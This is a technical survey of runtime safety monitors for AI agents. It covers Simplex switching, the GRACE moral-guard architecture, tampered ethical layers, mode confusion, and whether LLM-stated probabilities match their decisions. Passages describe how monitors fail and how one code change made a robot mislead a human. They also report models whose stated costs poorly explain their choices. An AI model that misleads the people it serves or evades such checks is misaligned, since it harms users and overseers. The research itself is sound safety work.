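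A controller's command is often harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can tell at the time whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks whether the system could still recover after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definitions. An admissible state is one that satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable set R contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside R from then on. If x is the current state, u is the complex controller's proposed command, and x′ is the state that u is predicted to produce by the next check, the switching condition is:

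switch to the simple controller if x′ is not in R

A common alternative is to shrink R by the furthest the state could move between checks and switch when the current state is outside the smaller set.

Suppose a cart is moving at 2 metres per second towards the edge of a loading dock. Its simple controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. A monitor checks the cart's position every half second. At 2.5 metres from the edge, waiting another half second would leave 1.5 metres, so the complex controller keeps control. At 1.8 metres, waiting that long would leave only 0.8 metres, so the monitor switches to the simple controller, which brakes.

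If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as strong, the cart needs 2 metres to stop, but the monitor is still set for 1. When the cart is 2 metres from the edge, the monitor lets the complex controller run for another half second. It then switches to the simple controller with 1 metre left, and the cart goes over the edge at about 1.4 metres per second. The simple controller and the switching code both worked as designed, but R was too large. If an engineer assumes very weak brakes that need 4 metres, R is too small, and the monitor switches to the simple controller whenever the cart is within 5 metres of the edge. That would be safe, but the complex controller could do little useful work on a small dock.

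In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated the recoverable region in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the simple controller. They then simulated the robot with the same equations and reversed its steering for three seconds to imitate a fault. In four sets of 1,000 runs, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.982 metres of its path.

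On the physical robot, one-step prediction failed in every setup, with the largest deviations ranging from 5.4 to 11.4 metres. Ten steps failed in two of nine combinations of controller and path, although a more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, had suggested that ten would be enough. With fifteen steps, deviations stayed within 0.69 metres in all nine. The proof didn't fully apply to the robot because its equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead added a margin, but Jäger and colleagues chose that margin by trial. Longer prediction also makes the monitor intervene earlier, which limits the complex controller.

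With twelve steps, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an urban track. Excluding the start and finish, the monitor intervened three times in three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

In another test, the monitor could choose between two simple fallback controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that recovered sooner. This made the system less restrictive in the idealised simulation, where the monitor could let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one of the controllers. But having two controllers also added a way to fail. Both of the ten-step failures on the real robot occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery.

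The monitor needs a separate rule for handing control back. If it did so as soon as the system re-entered R, control could switch rapidly between the two controllers near the boundary, which engineers call chattering. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a waiting period, called a dwell time, to let the simple controller stabilise the robot. Jäger and colleagues instead wait until the robot enters a smaller region close to its path.

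The guarantee also depends on the monitor and the simple controller running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the simple controller removes the protection. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor that can also trigger a switch, so the design can handle some physical failures as well as software ones.

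The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs a predefined roll and pull but can't fly the rest of the mission. The Boeing 777 has a more capable fallback. According to Sha, the 777's secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the more sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle.

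### Simplex for language-model agents

A refund agent could use Simplex for its budget. Suppose the firm allows at most 10,000 dollars a day in refunds that no person has reviewed. The fallback is to pass every claim to a person. The state is the total of unreviewed refunds paid that day, and the agent switches to the fallback if the next refund would take that total above 10,000 dollars. The agent can predict the new total exactly, because a 200-dollar refund adds 200 dollars. The rule would limit the damage even if a language model approved every claim.

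Defining R is much harder for an email that might disclose private information. The agent can't take back the disclosure, so a fallback that starts afterwards is too late. The monitor would have to detect the disclosure in the draft, which may require another language model.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt such methods to language-model agents, because these agents fail through unreliable reasoning and broken protocols, not hardware faults or explicit logic errors. The cause of failure seems less important than this suggests, since Sha's sorting system works whatever made the fast program fail. The harder problem is describing an office agent's state well enough to predict whether it can recover.

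Some designs borrow Simplex's separation without its formal guarantees. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, claims no such guarantees. In it, a language model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator checks whether the action is eligible and reports the first test the action failed. Nowaczyk describes a diagnosis agent for vehicle power systems with a supervisor that can halt it when checks fail. The agent then takes no physical action, gives a short explanation and refers the case to a person. Halting is a sensible fallback there, but not for an aircraft in flight. In the refund agent, halting protects the firm's money but makes an honest customer wait.

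### GRACE

Simplex limits a controller based on the states the system might reach. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose limiting it based on moral reasons. They object that most agents use one opaque procedure to decide both what would achieve the goal and what is allowed. This makes it hard to see why the agent acted, challenge the decision or verify the moral part separately. Such agents may also behave badly in situations unlike those in their training.

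GRACE separates the two questions with three modules. The moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible. The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, picks a specific action to achieve the goal within those limits. The guard checks that action before the agent carries it out. In simplified notation, one cycle is:

Φ = MoralModule(o)

a′ = DecisionModule(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

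Here, o is the latest observation, Φ is the set of permissible kinds of action, a′ is the proposed action, and a is the action the agent takes. Each module keeps its own memory. If the guard rejects a′, it can have the decision-making module choose again or propose an alternative.

The moral module works with broad kinds of action, such as "report a risk of harm", while the agent performs specific ones, such as dialling a number. The guard must determine whether dialling that number counts as reporting the risk. It may be able to do this exactly in simple cases, but where the outcome is uncertain it may have only a probability.

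The moral module's reasons take the form of defaults, which are rules that hold unless a higher-ranked rule defeats them. Jahn and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical AI therapist:

| Rule | Fact | Favoured kind of action | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some information is private | Protect the information | Below rules 2 and 3 |
| 2 | The patient has expressed a wish | Follow the wish | Above rule 1 |
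| 3, added later | Harm is foreseeable | Report the risk | Above rule 1 |

The therapist starts with only rules 1 and 2. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The message reveals his location, so rule 1 applies and permits only actions that protect that information. The decision-making module can't alert the emergency services effectively without disclosing where he is, so it does nothing. The guard approves because doing nothing keeps his location private.

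GRACE relies on a moral advisor to correct such gaps. The advisor might be a human overseer, an expert committee or a set of agreed norms. It returns the action it objects to, the kind of action it expected, and the reason. Here it objects to doing nothing and states that the agent should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable. The moral module checks whether reporting was in Φ. It wasn't, so the moral module's own rules were at fault, and it adds rule 3. If reporting had been the only permissible option, the fault would have been in the decision-making module and the guard. This check is useful for locating an error, but it requires a record of Φ.

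The new rule, rule 3, outranks rule 1 because rule 1 applied in the case that the advisor criticised. Rule 2 didn't apply in that case, so rules 2 and 3 remain unranked. The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene, and all three rules apply. Rule 3 defeats rule 1, but rules 2 and 3 are still unranked, so following his wish and reporting the risk are both permissible.

The decision-making module now has to choose. In the example, it starts a call to report the risk, which the guard would reject if the number didn't belong to an emergency service. But the guard would also have approved doing nothing, as the patient wished, so the opaque part of the agent is again making the most serious choice in the example. Jahn and colleagues consider this an advantage because a neural network can estimate how real the danger is. Sending unresolved conflicts of this kind to a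 person would be safer.

The moral module may also send its justification with Φ, so that the decision-making module can learn why some actions are ruled out, and it forwards the advisor's corrections to whichever module was at fault. A formal rule still depends on correct facts. For example, if the moral module doesn't recognise an indirect message as a sign of self-harm, rule 3 doesn't apply.

The same structure can hold laws or company policies. If a law entitled customers to refunds for faulty goods, a refund agent's legal module could leave "pay" as the only permissible action for those claims. The agent would then have to pay whether it used the expected-cost, worst-case or threshold rule. The AWS gateway rules only permit or forbid a proposed tool call, whereas GRACE gives the decision module its limits before it chooses and checks the choice afterwards.

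Its practical value is still uncertain. It has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues plan to measure how much the moral limits reduce performance, how reliably agents follow them, and whether real overseers can give useful corrections.

### How easily an ethical layer can change sides

If people can revise an agent's moral module, they can also make it worse. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two small humanoid robots playing a version of the shell game. One robot stood in for a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and had an "ethical layer" that could help the first.

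About once a second, the layer considered five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the human would follow any pointing. It then scored the outcome for each robot:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the robot's final distance in metres from the wrong button. Ending at the wrong button scores about 0.08, and ending a metre away scores almost 1. If the gap between the best and worst actions was greater than 0.2, the layer enforced the best one.

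The robot's behavior toward the human depended on one line of code. When the layer used the human's score, the robot pointed out the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. When it used the robot's own score, the robot went to the correct button itself and ignored the human. When it used the negative of the human's score, the robot directed the human away from the correct button, even though it gained nothing.

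Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this problem comes with any ethical robot. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and what would hurt them, and the same predictions can be used to exploit them. They conclude that building ethical robots also makes it easier to build unethical ones, and that without legislation, the development of ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse.

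Someone could also turn a model-driven agent against its users by changing its instructions or training it further, so arguably this isn't mainly a problem with separate modules. A separate layer at least makes the change easier to find, because an inspector comparing two versions of the code would see the new minus sign. Further training might alter a huge number of a model's internal values without leaving anything so readable. But the inspector needs access to the code, and a dishonest manufacturer may not give it.

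Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical remedy in which the robot checks its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if they don't match. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers. It would probably work better against an outsider who tampers with one robot than against a manufacturer who controls both the robot and the server.

GRACE's guard would offer little protection against someone who could edit the moral module, because the guard checks actions against the Φ that the module produces. If that person ranked privacy above preventing harm, the guard would again approve doing nothing in the first therapy case. If the guard had a few fixed prohibitions of its own, an attacker would have to change both the module and the guard, but legitimate revisions would also be slower.

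The experiment shows convincingly that an ethical layer can't guarantee good behaviour. It is weaker evidence that developing such layers makes the world more dangerous overall, because a malicious designer could build the prediction software without building an ethical robot. Vanderelst and Winfield insist that people, not robots, are responsible, but that doesn't settle who is legally responsible after someone changes a module.

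### Mode confusion

Even when nobody has tampered with an agent, the people working with it may not know which procedure is in control. Aviation researchers have studied this problem for decades, because an aircraft's automation can respond differently to the same input depending on its mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as doing something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response depends on it, so blaming only the person overlooks part of the cause.

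Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected studies of how airline pilots use the flight management system, which can automatically guide an aircraft along a planned route. They found that adding modes without helping pilots keep track of them created new kinds of error. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The report's opening paper adds that poorly designed technology tends to burden people most when they are busiest.

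The problem persisted as pilots gained experience with automation. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted an airline industry call for prompt action against common mode errors and reported that new navigation methods were keeping attention on the issue. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, says pilots still struggle to move from supervising the automation to taking control in time. Airlines train pilots extensively in the sequence of modes, and cockpits display the current mode, but these measures haven't been enough.

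Barshi, who works at NASA, gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. The pilots probably didn't realise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of changing to navigation mode, and this likely contributed to the shootdown. An alert that appeared only when the mode changed would not have helped them. Barshi recommends that systems show their current state, any approaching change, and any expected change whose conditions aren't met.

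The basic problem is likely to carry over to AI agents, though these findings don't provide an error rate for them. Pilots have far more training than most people who supervise a refund agent, but they may have only seconds to react. Suppose an employee adds the note "customer phoned, please settle" to a claim. The note has no effect if the decision table is in control, because the table has no column for it, but it might cause a payment if the router has sent the claim to a language model. An employee who learned how the agent behaves from one kind of claim could easily be wrong about the other.

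A mode display could help that employee, but some switches are too fast for a person to follow. In one of Jäger and colleagues' real-world runs, a sudden change in the planned path caused a false alarm, and the simple controller took over for a single control period of 0.05 seconds. An observer would have needed a log to learn which controller had been active.

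## The estimates that a decision rule depends on

An explicit rule shows how an agent turned its estimates into an action, but in many agents a language model produces those estimates. For the 200-dollar claim, the module that minimises expected cost chooses to pay unless the fraud probability p is above 0.20, in which case it passes the case to a person. Raising the estimate from 0.19 to 0.21 therefore makes the customer wait for a review instead of being paid. An auditor can recompute the threshold without learning why the model estimated 0.21.

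The firm has little at stake this close to the threshold, since paying at 0.21 would cost it an expected 42 dollars instead of the 40 for a review. Whether the claim is paid or reviewed matters much more to the customer. Larger errors in the estimate are expensive for the firm too. If the model estimates 0.15 for a kind of claim that is fraudulent 40 percent of the time, the agent pays all of those claims and loses an average of 80 dollars on each, twice the cost of a review.

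### Calibration

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of all the claims that a calibrated model puts at 0.15, about 15 percent should turn out to be fraudulent. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts estimates into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and averages the gaps:

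ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total, p_b is the bin's average estimate, and f_b is the share of its claims that were fraudulent. Suppose 800 claims have an average estimate of 0.05 and 6 percent are fraudulent, while another 200 have an average estimate of 0.30 and 45 percent are fraudulent. The ECE is only 0.038, although the model underestimates the fraud rate by 15 percentage points for a fifth of the claims.

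A calibrated model can also be useless. If 10 percent of claims are fraudulent, a model that answers 0.10 every time is perfectly calibrated, and the agent pays every 200-dollar claim. The model must also give fraudulent claims higher numbers than honest ones, which is separate from calibration. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, compared small models that decide at each pause in a conversation whether an assistant should offer a hint. The model that ranked the pauses best had the worst calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the best-calibrated model.

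### Whether a stated probability matches the model's choices

A decision module that receives only a number from the model, even a well-calibrated one, may lack evidence that the model would have used if it had made the choice itself.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this with GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four diagnosis tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. For each of 200 cases per task, they asked each model how likely the patient was to have the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

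Their conditional-independence test looks at cases where the model stated the same probability. If that number contains everything relevant that the model took from the evidence, its action shouldn't help anyone predict who is really ill. In symbols:

A ⊥ θ | p

If the stated probability p captures everything the model knows about the true outcome θ, its action A is independent of θ once p is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 refund claims a 0.15 probability of fraud but, when asked separately, would refuse 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be fraudulent more often than the other 80, the model had information that the 0.15 left out. The expected-cost module, which uses only the stated probability, would pay all 100. The test works without knowing how the model weighs different errors, because a nearly rational agent's costs can't give its actions any extra information about which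 claims are fraudulent.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, but by different amounts. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true outcome by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 or 6 percent for the other three models. For two of those three, the confidence interval included zero. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the failures are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but on the heart disease task the reduction was 10 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 22 percent for DeepSeek R1, so a firm would need to run the test on its own task.

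Their monotonicity test checks whether a model's choices shift towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient as the stated probability rises. They sorted the probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and compared the mix of actions across the groups. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six were consistent with a weaker version that allows flat stretches, and one, Llama on fever, failed even that. Passing both tests would show only that a model's answers look like those of a nearly rational agent who held the stated belief, and a model that misreported skilfully could also pass.

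In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) looked for a consistent threshold in models' decisions. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models 512 sequences of nine programming contracts. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar, and each model could solve about half the tasks. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A threshold on the stated chance, which could vary with the model's winnings so far, predicted nearly all of its decisions.

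The decisions were still poor because every model overestimated its chances, even after failing repeatedly. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable over the nine contracts, mainly by accepting fewer of them rather than by getting better at identifying the ones they could solve. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports a similar conclusion.

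The design of the contract experiment probably makes the models look more consistent than they are. A model wrote its probability and its decision in the same reply, so it could fit the decision to the number it had just written. The diagnosis study is a stricter test because the probability and the decision came from separate conversations.

A good decision-maker should also move its threshold when the penalty for errors changes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91 percent for a penalty of 10 and 99 percent for a penalty of 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. So a model may have a fairly stable threshold,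 as in the contract experiment, and still fail to adjust it when the penalty changes.

When Wang and colleagues instead applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This is good evidence for moving the rule outside the model. But all ten models still scored below zero, which is what a model would score by always abstaining. The formula is optimal when the probabilities it uses are accurate, but these models were badly overconfident.

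A stated probability seems to predict a model's choices better when the model is more capable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. In the best models, one stated probability predicted answers over 90 percent as well as the number inferred from all the other answers.

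They also instructed models to act above a given probability, such as 20 percent, and expressed the same thresholds as error costs and as bets. Of the three models shown in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the intended thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was worded as a bet. A weak model handling refunds could therefore make different decisions under "review above 20 percent" and "a paid fraud costs five times as much as a review", although they are the same policy.

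The estimate also depends on chance. In tests of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in the stated probability for a single case came from differences in the reasoning the model generated before answering. Suppose a model's fraud estimates for one claim are normally distributed around 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the agent sends claims with estimates above 0.20 to a person. It would send this claim to a person in about 16 percent of runs and pay it in the rest. Averaging four independent estimates would reduce this to about 2 percent, but it wouldn't correct a consistent error.

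### The costs behind a model's choices

A model that makes the choice itself also has to weigh one error against another, and the penalties it assigns to each may not be written down anywhere. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred these penalties from the decisions of the same four models on similar diagnosis tasks. They calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain each model's actions, given its stated probabilities. They also asked the models what penalties they used. The table gives the percentage of decisions that match each set of penalties.

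| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 98.8 |

The fitted costs have an advantage because they are derived from the models' own decisions. Even allowing for that, the reported costs explain those decisions poorly, and an auditor shouldn't accept them as an explanation.

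Including a probability in the prompt made the models more consistent, but it also changed the costs their decisions implied. They deferred less, as if deferring had become more expensive, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. A firm that added a fraud score to a model's prompt might therefore unintentionally reduce the number of cases sent for review. By contrast, changing p in the expected-cost module does not change the costs of 200, 120 and 40 dollars.

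When the prompt stated the desired costs, the implied costs usually moved towards them but often fell short or overshot. For GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the implied costs moved the wrong way in a quarter of the settings.

### Replacing the model under a fixed rule

Suppose the refund firm installs a new model that ranks claims exactly as the old one did but doubles the odds of fraud for each. An estimate of 0.15 becomes 0.26, so the agent sends for review a claim that it used to pay. This is equivalent to keeping the old model and lowering the threshold for review from 0.20 to 0.11 and the threshold for refusal from 0.67 to 0.50. The firm has in effect adopted a stricter refund policy, but an auditor who compared the decision module before and after the change would find no difference.

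Real replacements often change the ranking as well. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three models score machine-learning research proposals, using the same prompt and selecting the top 30 percent each time. The new version changed 37 percent of the selection for Qwen, 39 percent for Gemma and 59 percent for Mistral. Scoring the proposals again with the same version also changed the selection, so some of this was noise. The new versions added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, respectively, to the change from rescoring alone.

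The new Mistral version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. If a fraud model similarly returned 0.15 for nearly every claim, the agent would pay almost all 200-dollar claims, with a plausible explanation for each.

If a new model's scores have shifted but kept their order, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating. If the order has changed, no function of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, so they recommend rescoring everything or keeping the old model. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, they recommend not deploying the new model. They propose making about 200 test calls before the swap to determine which case applies. For a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a small test set correctly indicated a need for recalibration but underestimated the problem. The two versions placed 12.5 percent of the proposals in the test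 set on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33 percent in the full pool. Recalibration reduced the 33 percent to 19 percent.

Thresholds don't transfer well between models either. To keep false alarms at 2 percent, Talukder and Haque needed a threshold of 0.205 for one of their hint models and 0.725 for another. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) also found that the threshold has to match the incoming model, in a swap between two sizes of Qwen2.5. Sun varies the signal under a fixed rule in a retrieval experiment.

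A firm may not choose when the model behind its estimates is replaced. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, scores text and images for harmful content. Its documentation says that OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that customers may need to recalibrate policies that rely on the scores.

### Recalibrating after a swap

Recalibrating means fitting a function that turns the new model's numbers into more accurate probabilities. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, work through an example with Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They measure the error, find out which kinds of question it affects, fit a correction, validate it on items they didn't use for fitting, and then set the thresholds. Their main correction is temperature scaling. If zᵢ is the model's raw score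 for option i, the corrected probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With two options, T = 2 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.81.

Laya's overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 looked acceptable, but it was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. On questions with 11 or more options, its average confidence was 0.95 and it was right 72 percent of the time. On questions with three to five options, its confidence was about 0.05 too low. Applying one temperature to all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173. Fitting a separate temperature for each type of question reduced the average ECE per type from 0.143 to 0.073, and ten labelled items per type were enough to reach 0.089. These figures come from synthetic items that a language model labelled, but a model that estimates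 refund fraud could easily look accurate overall while underestimating fraud on electronics and overestimating it on clothing.

Khan and Misri then let Laya answer only when its confidence was high enough to keep errors near 10 percent. Recalibration raised the share of questions it answered from 7 to 46 percent. Setting a separate cut-off for each type of question, without recalibrating, raised it to 45 percent. Adjusting cut-offs may therefore be enough for a rule that only compares an estimate with a cut-off. The expected-cost module multiplies the estimate by the size of the claim, so it needs accurate probabilities across the whole range.

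Most of the work is collecting labelled cases, since the calculations take a fraction of a second. This would be especially hard for refunds, because the firm may never learn whether a refused claim was honest or a paid one was fraudulent. It could have people investigate a random sample, but even 100 investigated claims that the model had scored near 0.20 would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 0.20 from 0.15. Those reviews would cost 4,000 dollars at 40 dollars each, and the firm would have to repeat them after every swap.

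*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that recalibration also can't recover information that the score never contained. If a new model gives both an honest customer and a member of a fraud ring a score of 0.15, recalibration will still give them the same score. This is probably why recalibrating the stated probabilities in the diagnosis study didn't help them pass the conditional-independence test.

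## Explicit decision rules compared with letting the model decide

Much of the case for explicit decision rules depends on whether they turn an agent's estimates into better actions than a model does with the same information. Sun, a researcher at IBM, tested this in April 2026 with three tasks: scheduling a meeting, finding a person in a network, and deciding when to stop searching for an answer. In each task, a language model chose the next action in one version of the agent, while in another a fixed rule chose it using computed signals, which often came from the same model.

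### Scheduling a meeting

The agent had to create a calendar entry with a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees. The user's request left out zero to four of these fields, and some requests also contained a useless reference such as "Jack's usual slot". A second language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. The agent had six turns, and on each it could ask a question or try to create the entry.

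In the prompted version, the model received a list of the four fields and an instruction to ask about anything missing or unclear. In the rule version, a model call marked each field as provided or not, and code then chose the action. If the last attempt had failed, the agent asked a question. Otherwise, it created the entry if the user had provided all four fields, or asked about any missing ones. Sun ran each of eight scenarios ten times with Granite 4 Micro, a very small IBM model, and repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

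| Missing fields | Granite, model chooses | Granite, rule chooses | Llama, model chooses | Llama, rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 45 | 90 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

Only one scenario had four missing fields, so Granite's 10 percent is one success in ten runs. The gap between that and ten out of ten is still too large to be luck. In those runs, the prompted model made about three premature attempts to create the entry, which left about three turns for questions. If it had asked for one field at a time and made no premature attempts, it could have finished in five turns.

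The rule version had two advantages besides the rule itself. Its question generator was instructed to ask for all the missing fields at once, so it needed only 1.4 questions on average in the hardest scenario. Its code also kept a list of confirmed fields, while the prompted model had to infer from the conversation which fields were already confirmed. An engineer could give a prompted model both aids and still let it decide. The experiment shows that the whole arrangement worked better, but not how much of the improvement came from the rule.

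### Finding the faulty part

With Llama, the rule version did worst when the request was complete except for the duration, succeeding in only half of those runs. In the log of one failed run, the sufficiency score was 0.75, which was correct because the user had provided three of the four fields. The list of missing fields correctly contained only the duration, but the agent asked about the date and time. The estimate and the decision were both right, so the fault was in the part that wrote the question. When Sun instructed that part to ask only about the listed fields and changed nothing else, the success rate in that scenario rose to 100 percent.

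A transcript of the prompted agent would also have shown a bad question, but an engineer couldn't easily tell from it which repair the agent needed. The model might have wrongly identified the date as missing, or it might have correctly identified the duration as missing and worded the question badly.

The log also helped with a second fault. When a user asked for a meeting with "the usual team", Llama marked the attendees as provided and then entered "the usual team" as a person's name. The decision rule was correct in both cases, and the log helped because it recorded the rule's inputs and outputs.

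### Searching a network of people

In the second experiment, the agent had a partial description of one of 200 people. It could ask for another attribute, visit a candidate to see their full profile, or reject that candidate and try another. Sun added a version that described the policy in the prompt, to test whether a model could follow it without code. All the versions succeeded every time in the two easiest of the five scenarios. The table gives success percentages for the other three, with 20 runs each.

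| Scenario | Retry without asking | Model chooses | Model chooses, policy in prompt | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 people match the description | 45 | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| First visit is wrong, many candidates remain | 65 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| First visit is wrong and rules out someone else | 60 | 35 | 35 | 100 |

Describing the policy in the prompt worked about as well as the rule in the first two of these scenarios, where each run counts for 5 percentage points. However, the prompt gave only general advice, such as that with many candidates "clarifying first is usually safer". The coded rule had exact thresholds, allowing a first visit only when at most two candidates remained or only one attribute was unknown.

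In Sun's worked example of the hardest scenario, 12 people match at first. The agent asks for a location, which leaves five, and then visits the wrong person. Another candidate has the same profile as that person, so the code rules out both and three remain. Sun attributes the prompted versions' failures to the model choosing without this updated list. If that is right, the experiment compares a rule that has the updated list with a model that doesn't, and can't show whether the model would have chosen well with the same information. Sun's appendices are inconsistent about whether the model received the new count on the next turn.

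The difference in success is real, but Sun's explanation for it also doesn't fit the averages well. The two prompted versions asked only 0.05 and 0.20 questions per run and made about four wrong visits, so they usually started visiting people without narrowing the list first. A missing update after the first visit can't explain why they skipped that step. The rule version averaged two questions per run and never backtracked, but in the worked example it asks one and backtracks twice.

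### Missing information and disobedience

Other experiments have changed the state information on its own. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol sub-goals that it could not complete, where the right response was to hand control back for replanning. The model did so correctly 0.4 percent of the time, and 94.5 percent when the prompt included the relevant facts about the current state. Random state information didn't help. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) restored a missing earlier result, which raised accuracy to 100 percent on the steps that needed it. Adding irrelevant text of the same length gave 0 percent. Missing state can therefore make a capable model fail almost completely, and supplying it can fix the problem without any decision rule.

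*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) comes closest to separating the two explanations. The agent received a project plan and had to carry out each step once, when the user asked for it and its prerequisites were complete. Sometimes the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone.

One version of the agent had only the conversation. Another also had an accurate checklist. In a third, the model was told on each turn what the state implied, for example that the step was already done. A fourth added a gate, written in code, that blocked invalid actions. The table shows the percentage of ten-step projects that the agent completed without a mistake.

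| Version | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25 | 38 | 80 |
| Accurate checklist | 32 | 55 | 80 |
| Instruction on each turn | 68 | 84 | 88 |
| Instruction and gate | 98 | 98 | 95 |

Without reasoning, the models often repeated a step even though the checklist marked it as done, so missing information was only part of the problem. Enforcing the rule helped. Letting the larger model reason before each reply closed most of the gap.

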